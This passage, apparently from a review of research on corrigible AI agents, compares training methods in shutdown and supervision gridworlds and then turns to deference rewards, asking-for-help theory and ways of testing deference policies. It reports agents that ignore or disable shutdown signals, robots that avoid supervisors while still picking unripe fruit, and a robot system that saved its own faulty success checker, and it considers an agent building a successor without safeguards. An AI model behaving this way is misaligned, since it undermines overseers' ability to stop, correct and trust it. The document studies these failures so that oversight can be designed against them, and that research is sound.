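The first test extends the off-switch gridworld. A robot must cross two squares to reach a goal, and each has a 90% chance of shutting it down. One sends a proper shutdown signal, which the robot can choose to ignore, and the other an improper one. Each square has a button that disables it. The robot should disable the improper square, leave the other alone and accept any shutdown there. Hudson trained each type of robot 64 times. With both squares active, the results were:

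| Training | Accepted proper shutdown | Ignored it | Disabled its square | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2 for accepting | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| Bonus of 128 for accepting | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| Unable to ignore the signal | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |

The transformed robot accepted shutdown about as often as the square sent a signal. When the proper square was inactive, the robot reached the goal every time. If a designer simply forces an agent to obey, the agent may disable the square instead, as most of the robots in the last row did.

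The comparison with the large bonus is less convincing. Reaching the goal was worth 32, so a robot that maximised its reward would have sought out a shutdown worth 128. The robot offered this bonus accepted shutdown only 9% of the time, which suggests that training hadn't finished. All the robots had first practised on routes where they rejected shutdown. The transformed robot then earned its bonus of 8 on every move, while the others could earn theirs only when a shutdown occurred, so some of its lead may come from faster learning.

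In the second test, the robot earned a reward of 1 for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe ones. When fruit was plentiful, the acceptance rate was 97.7% for the transformed robot and 5.1% for the standard one. A large bonus for accepting worked almost as well (96.4%), but robots trained that way often passed up a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one.

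Robots that couldn't reject updates picked an average of 5.2 unripe fruits when unsupervised and only 0.3 when supervised. They had learned to avoid the supervisor and went on picking unripe fruit, much like an agent trained with a penalty for corrections.

Hudson calls the results preliminary and leaves tests on language models to later work. The method can also prevent an agent from learning from corrections. If the original reward for a correction is −1 and the predictor assumes that the agent could have rejected it, the penalty disappears from the estimate, so the agent has no reason to avoid the mistake or ask about it. As with safe interruptibility, the designer needs another measure of harm.

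### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a duty in its own right. The agent has five rewards, in order of priority:

- deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off
- access to the off switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works
- truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise
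- low impact: a penalty for changing other things that matter, such as the power supply
- the task itself: at most *B* in either direction.

Nayebi first argues that, in some worlds, an agent that maximises a single discounted reward can't meet all five of the usual conditions for corrigibility, which include shutting down on request and not interfering with the shutdown switch. The proof covers worlds where shutdown earns 0 forever, the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, and some catastrophes earn a positive reward.

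This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If shutdown earns nothing and tampering earns more than honest work, a reward maximiser will avoid shutdown and choose tampering. The result doesn't rule out every single-number reward, because Nayebi's own agent adds its five rewards into one number, using fixed weights. Hudson's agent also has a single reward, but its discount factor is 0, a case the proof excludes.

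The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain lower down can make up for a loss higher up. For deference, the condition is

*α*₁ > *α*₃ + *α*₄ / 2 + *B* × *α*₅,

where *α*₁ to *α*₅ are the weights in the order above. Suppose *B* is 10 and the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. Acting alone instead of waiting loses 200. The most the agent could gain in return is 120 from truthfulness, 50 from low impact and 20 from the task, or 190 in total. Waiting therefore wins by at least 10, and Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, whatever the agent and the overseer each know.

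That is also the main problem with using it as a deference policy. The agent asks before every action, and that policy did worst in the example of 1,000 tasks and would soon wear out a reviewer.

Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people assumes that the overseer stays alert anyway. It uses conditions from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, who show that an agent does no harm on average if three things hold:

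- obedience: it shuts down when told to
- vigilance: the overseer orders a shutdown whenever, on what they know, continuing would be worse
- caution: shutting it down does no harm on average, so it can't make itself indispensable.

Nayebi's rewards secure obedience, but vigilance depends on the overseer, and a tired reviewer isn't vigilant. Carey and Everitt note that even when all three conditions hold, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

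### What the guarantees allow for

Learned rewards are never exact, so Nayebi also limits how often the agent can fail, by acting alone, switching itself off, lying or causing avoidable side effects. For a single decision,

*P*(failure) ≤ *C* × (planning error + 4 × reward error).

*C* depends on how far apart the weights are. With the weights above, and if every side effect has an impact penalty of at least 0.5, *C* is 0.32. If planning is perfect and the total reward is never off by more than 0.1, the agent fails at most 13% of the time. Once the error can reach about 0.8, the limit on failures exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. That error is only about half a per cent of the total reward for an honest agent that waits, which is around 170. Larger weights don't help, because they magnify errors in the rewards by the same factor.

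The error in this formula is also the maximum error across all possible situations. Nayebi's summary describes the rewards as learned to a small mean-squared error, but a model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in rare cases, often the cases where an agent most needs to ask a human.

The guarantee for tasks with several steps is weaker still. It holds only if each safety margin exceeds 2*γ* / (1 − *γ*) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by *B*. The margin that prevents side effects is always smaller than the low-impact weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor *γ* is below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for at most about 1% of its full value, and a travel program would give almost no weight to a loss that came to light at the hotel step.

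### Where the deference reward comes from

In Nayebi's game, the deference reward does not have to be learned, because the agent has only three moves and one of them is to wait. An agent with a command line has no move labelled "wait", so someone has to decide which of its actions count as waiting. For example, it might write a script that deletes files overnight, or ask for approval with a description that leaves out the risk.

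For language models, Nayebi suggests basing the deference reward on the probability that the model produces a stop token, the marker that ends its output. This reward measures whether the model stops, but not whether it stops before the harmful step or gives the overseer the information they need to decide. Nayebi lists more data, continued testing and automatic adjustment of the weights as remaining work, and describes the rest of the problem as ordinary machine learning.

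The ranking makes errors in this reward more serious. With the weights above, a model that misclassifies a way of bypassing the overseer as waiting adds 200 to the agent's total, ten times the largest difference the task can make. An agent that searches for high reward will tend to find such errors.

To reduce the number of questions, a designer could replace the fixed +1 for waiting with a reward for asking only when it is worthwhile. The agent would then have to estimate its chance of error and the harm an error would do. If those estimates came from a log of corrections with a 40% catch rate, the deference reward would lead the agent to stop asking about the unusual tasks, and no lower-ranked objective could outweigh that reward.

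## Keeping some rules fixed and testing the learned policy

A deference policy trained on a log with a 40% catch rate stops asking about tasks it should ask about, and a better algorithm can't correct for what the log leaves out. A designer can limit the damage by keeping a few written rules that training can't change and testing the policy on evidence from outside the log.

### Four rules to keep

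Irreversible actions should always go to a human. A policy learns where it errs by making errors, and even one may be unacceptable if nobody can undo it. An intervention reward also doesn't depend on how serious an error is, so it can't teach the agent which questions matter most. Listing the irreversible actions is difficult. Sending an email can't be undone, for example, but a person who had to approve every email would soon approve them without reading them. The rule works best for actions that are both hard to undo and very harmful if wrong, and the designer has to guess in advance which ones those are.

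The overseer should be able to stop the agent at any time, whether or not the agent asks for help. In the Oversight Game, the overseer could correct the agent only when it asked, so the overseer couldn't step in when the agent should have asked but didn't. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends that a service outside the learning system's control hold the emergency stop and the authority to approve new versions. This rule doesn't make the agent ask more questions, but it helps only if someone is watching. Stopping halfway can also do harm, for instance when an agent has cancelled a family's old flights but hasn't yet booked the new ones.

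A random share of actions should always be reviewed, because the agent's choices don't determine which ones are selected. If the policy could set that share and each review carried a penalty, training would push the share to zero.

Finally, the system should have no way to change its own reward or log. The same review describes a simulated robot system, SEAR, in which an agent saved its own program for judging success. The program was wrong on 91% of the 699 later attempts it counted as successes. That run ended with a 4.6% success rate, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Write-protection stops an agent from editing the program that checks a grasp, but not from moving the camera so that the program can't detect the object slipping. People also have to keep revising a protected check as the robot gets stronger. Checking that the robot lifted the object is enough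 for a weak robot, but it doesn't detect a stronger robot crushing the object.

Fixed rules bring back some of the rigidity that learning was meant to remove, and they use up reviewers' time. In the 1,000-task example, suppose a reviewer has time for 200 reviews and catches every error. If all 200 go to unusual tasks, the total loss is 360. If fixed rules assign 90 of them to routine tasks, the total rises to 522, not much better than the 560 from never asking. Now suppose that an error on any of ten of those 90 routine tasks would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 10. Without the fixed rules the total is 558, and with them it is still 522. The rules reduce the total loss here because they cover a few very harmful errors that can't be distinguished from the others using the log. A longer list of milder cases would increase it.

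### Learning to ask when errors are permanent

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that an agent can try everything and make up for early errors with later successes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. No algorithm can guarantee a good result unless the agent has another source of information, such as a person it can ask.

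Being able to ask isn't enough either. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that makes *T* decisions and can ask a mentor, an overseer who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes that probability. Its *regret* is

*P*(mentor avoids catastrophe in all *T* decisions) − *P*(agent avoids catastrophe in all *T* decisions).

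They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so there are problems where the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes one. The proof divides situations into many groups, each with its own right action, so that asking about one group reveals nothing about the others. The agent can't ask about every group, so it has to guess the right action for the rest. Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but the risks accumulate. After 1,000 guesses with a 0.5% risk each, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is 0.7%.

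Their positive result rules out such problems with three assumptions.

- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn. Formally, it has finite *Littlestone dimension*, or it has finite *VC dimension* and the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the class can produce.
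- The mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Using the answer from another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm whose regret and share of decisions on which it asks the mentor both approach 0 as *T* grows. The algorithm keeps a learned estimate of the mentor's policy. It follows the estimate if the mentor has recommended the same action in a close enough situation, and asks otherwise. It also asks at random about familiar situations to correct the estimate.

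The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with almost no regret can have a 10% chance too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no nearly safe mentor exists.

The 2025 paper extends the result to an agent that must also do its task well, in a world where some moves are permanent and nobody resets it. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's when both start from the same place. The agent must observe the full state, and the mentor's action in a similar state must have similar effects on what happens next. Regret and the number of questions then both grow no faster than roughly

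*T*^((2*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Since this is slower than *T*, the agent gradually stops needing the mentor. How gradually depends on *n*. The table sets all constants and smaller factors aside and takes *T* as one million.

| Dimensions | Questions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 20 | 720,000 | 72% |
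| 500 | 986,000 | 99% |

These are growth rates of an upper limit, so a real agent might ask less. But for a state as complicated as a web page, the theorem guarantees very little. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't ready for practical use. They compare its need for exact distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Two bookings that differ by one digit in the date look nearly identical, but one of them may be a serious mistake.

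*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. Its average regret can still approach 0 if its inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, but not if every input is far from anything familiar, because then the agent has no safe way to explore.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that hands over control according to two fixed triggers, without using past corrections. The agent weighs many models of its world by how well they fit its experience. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing they could be as low as −*M*. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and might lose a lot.

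Normally the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, a discounted average of future rewards. It yields to a mentor in two cases:

- If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next step.
- At step *t*, there is also a random chance of 1 / *t*^(1/3) that a mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

If the agent assigns probability *p* to every future reward being −*M*, its expected value is at most 1 − (*M* + 1) × *p*. With *M* = 999, the agent yields whenever *p* is 0.2% or more.

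Ebtekar and Cohen prove three results, the first two of which assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that real rewards are never negative.

1. The agent learns to match its best mentor, leaving aside mentors it hardly ever picks. For any *ε* above 0, the expected number of the first *T* steps on which it falls short by *ε* or more grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3 + *ε*).
2. The expected number of steps on which low value triggers a handover is at most *M* / (1 − *γ*) × ln(1 / *w*), where *γ* is the discount factor and *w* is the weight the agent first gave to the true world.
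3. Take any event that a program of *k* bits can recognise. If *M* is at least 2^(*k* + *C*), where *C* is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event on its own initiative before a mentor has caused it. This requires the agent to consider every world that a computer could simulate.

The third result is unusual because nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance. If the mentors would never wipe a company's backups, and a short program can recognise a wiped backup, a large enough *M* keeps the agent from being the first to do it.

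However, the guarantees allow many handovers. With *M* = 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and a world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit in the second result is 6.9 million steps. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the *M* that the third result requires, which also doubles that limit. The random handovers also become rare very slowly. On the schedule used in the proof, with the same discount factor, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

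Ebtekar and Cohen point out other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, and they report no experiments with an approximation. The mentors must stay safe even when they take over in the middle of something the agent started. The agent can't distinguish harmful novelty from harmless novelty, so it may never achieve a result that its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original could be powerless to stop it.

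### Testing the policy before giving it authority

None of these theorems covers a deference policy that a company could deploy today, so the company has to test its own policy. A reasonable procedure has four steps.

1. Run the policy in parallel with the existing rules but without authority. It records whether it would act or ask, and the existing rules decide what happens.
2. Have people label a sample of the cases as risky or safe without seeing past corrections or the policy's choices. The sample must include actions that nobody corrected.
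3. Measure missed deferrals as a share of the risky cases, and needless deferrals as a share of the safe ones.
4. Give the policy authority over a small group of reversible actions. Widen the group only while both rates stay acceptable, and keep the previous version ready to take over again.

If the labels were based on past corrections, a policy that had learned to act alone wherever the overseer misses errors would get a perfect score, and the test would not detect the problem. Even independent labels become less useful with repeated use. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that developers who repeatedly use the same test cases to choose between versions end up with a version that suits those cases.

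The two rates have to stay separate because risky cases are usually rare. If 1% of cases are risky, a policy that never asks makes the right choice 99% of the time.

Running the learned policy in parallel with the existing rules can't show what would have happened in cases where the policy would have acted but the rules made the system ask. The policy may also ask less often once it carries out tasks itself, as the models in Pochampally's tests did, so the company has to measure both rates again after giving the policy some authority.

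### What 300 cases can show

Suppose the policy asks in all 300 risky cases in the test. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *m*)^300. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after *n* cases without a miss is 3 / *n*.

| Risky cases, no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
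|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A 1% limit may be good enough for refunds or hotel bookings, but it is too high when a miss can be a disaster. An agent that meets 10,000 risky cases a year could act alone in 100 of them and still have passed the test without a miss. To lower the limit to one such case a year, the company would need about 30,000 risky test cases. If only 1% of tasks are risky, it would have to collect three million tasks to find them.

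The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the agent will meet. Three hundred variations on ten situations provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases, and the test leaves out any risk the labellers didn't recognise. The best argument for sending irreversible actions to a human, however well the policy scores, is that no practical test can show that the policy makes the worst errors rarely enough.

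### Widening autonomy and going back

Developers must decide how much evidence to require before a new version of the policy replaces the old one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that testing updates before adopting them helped in one simulated study but hindered learning in another task. In the simulated study, a program revised a robot agent's software, and the agent got worse within a few rounds when the researchers accepted every revision. When a new version had to beat the current one first, success rose from 51% to 67%. In the other task, a simple artificial pushing task, a very cautious test accepted none of the proposed updates, and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. Robots that always adopted the update learned better than those using either test.

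A company should choose between these approaches based on how much harm a bad update could do. A loose test is enough for an update that affects only refunds under $50, since the company can reverse the update the next day. An update that affects a wider range of actions should have to pass a stricter test, including a check of each type of task, because the new version can do better on average and still fail at cases the old version handled.

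An old deference policy may not work with a newer task policy or log format, so the company has to store compatible versions together and restore them together if it rolls back. Test results no longer apply once an update changes how the task policy behaves.

### Counting all the human work

Takeovers are only part of the human work. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* separates the effort of controlling the system, teaching it, and checking it. Teaching and checking can take more effort even as controlling takes less. Here is an invented example, in hours per week.

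| Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over and answering questions | 30 | 10 |
| Demonstrating, correcting and labelling | 5 | 15 |
| Auditing, maintaining checks and approving updates | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 45 |

Direct control fell by two-thirds, but people worked five more hours. The fixed rules and tests described above all add to the last row. Hours spent watching should also be counted, even if the person never touches the controls.

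The review recommends that reports give these kinds of effort separately. For a deference policy, a useful report would list:

- what triggers a handover, who may respond and how quickly they can act
- how many cases and separate training runs the results cover, how the researchers chose the cases, and whether the people judging them agreed
- the work that went into failed runs, resets and repeat tests after updates
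- which decisions no longer need a person, and which new tasks people took on instead.

It should also record the purpose of each intervention. Otherwise, if a person takes the controls to prevent an accident and the developers later train on what that person did, the same few minutes could be counted twice, once as safety work and once as teaching.

More work can still save time overall if most of it comes at the start. Suppose a company spends 100 hours building a test set, which then saves ten hours of supervision a week and takes four hours a week to maintain. The company recovers the 100 hours after about 17 weeks. If it replaces the agent every 12 weeks and has to build a new test set each time, it never recovers the hours it spends.
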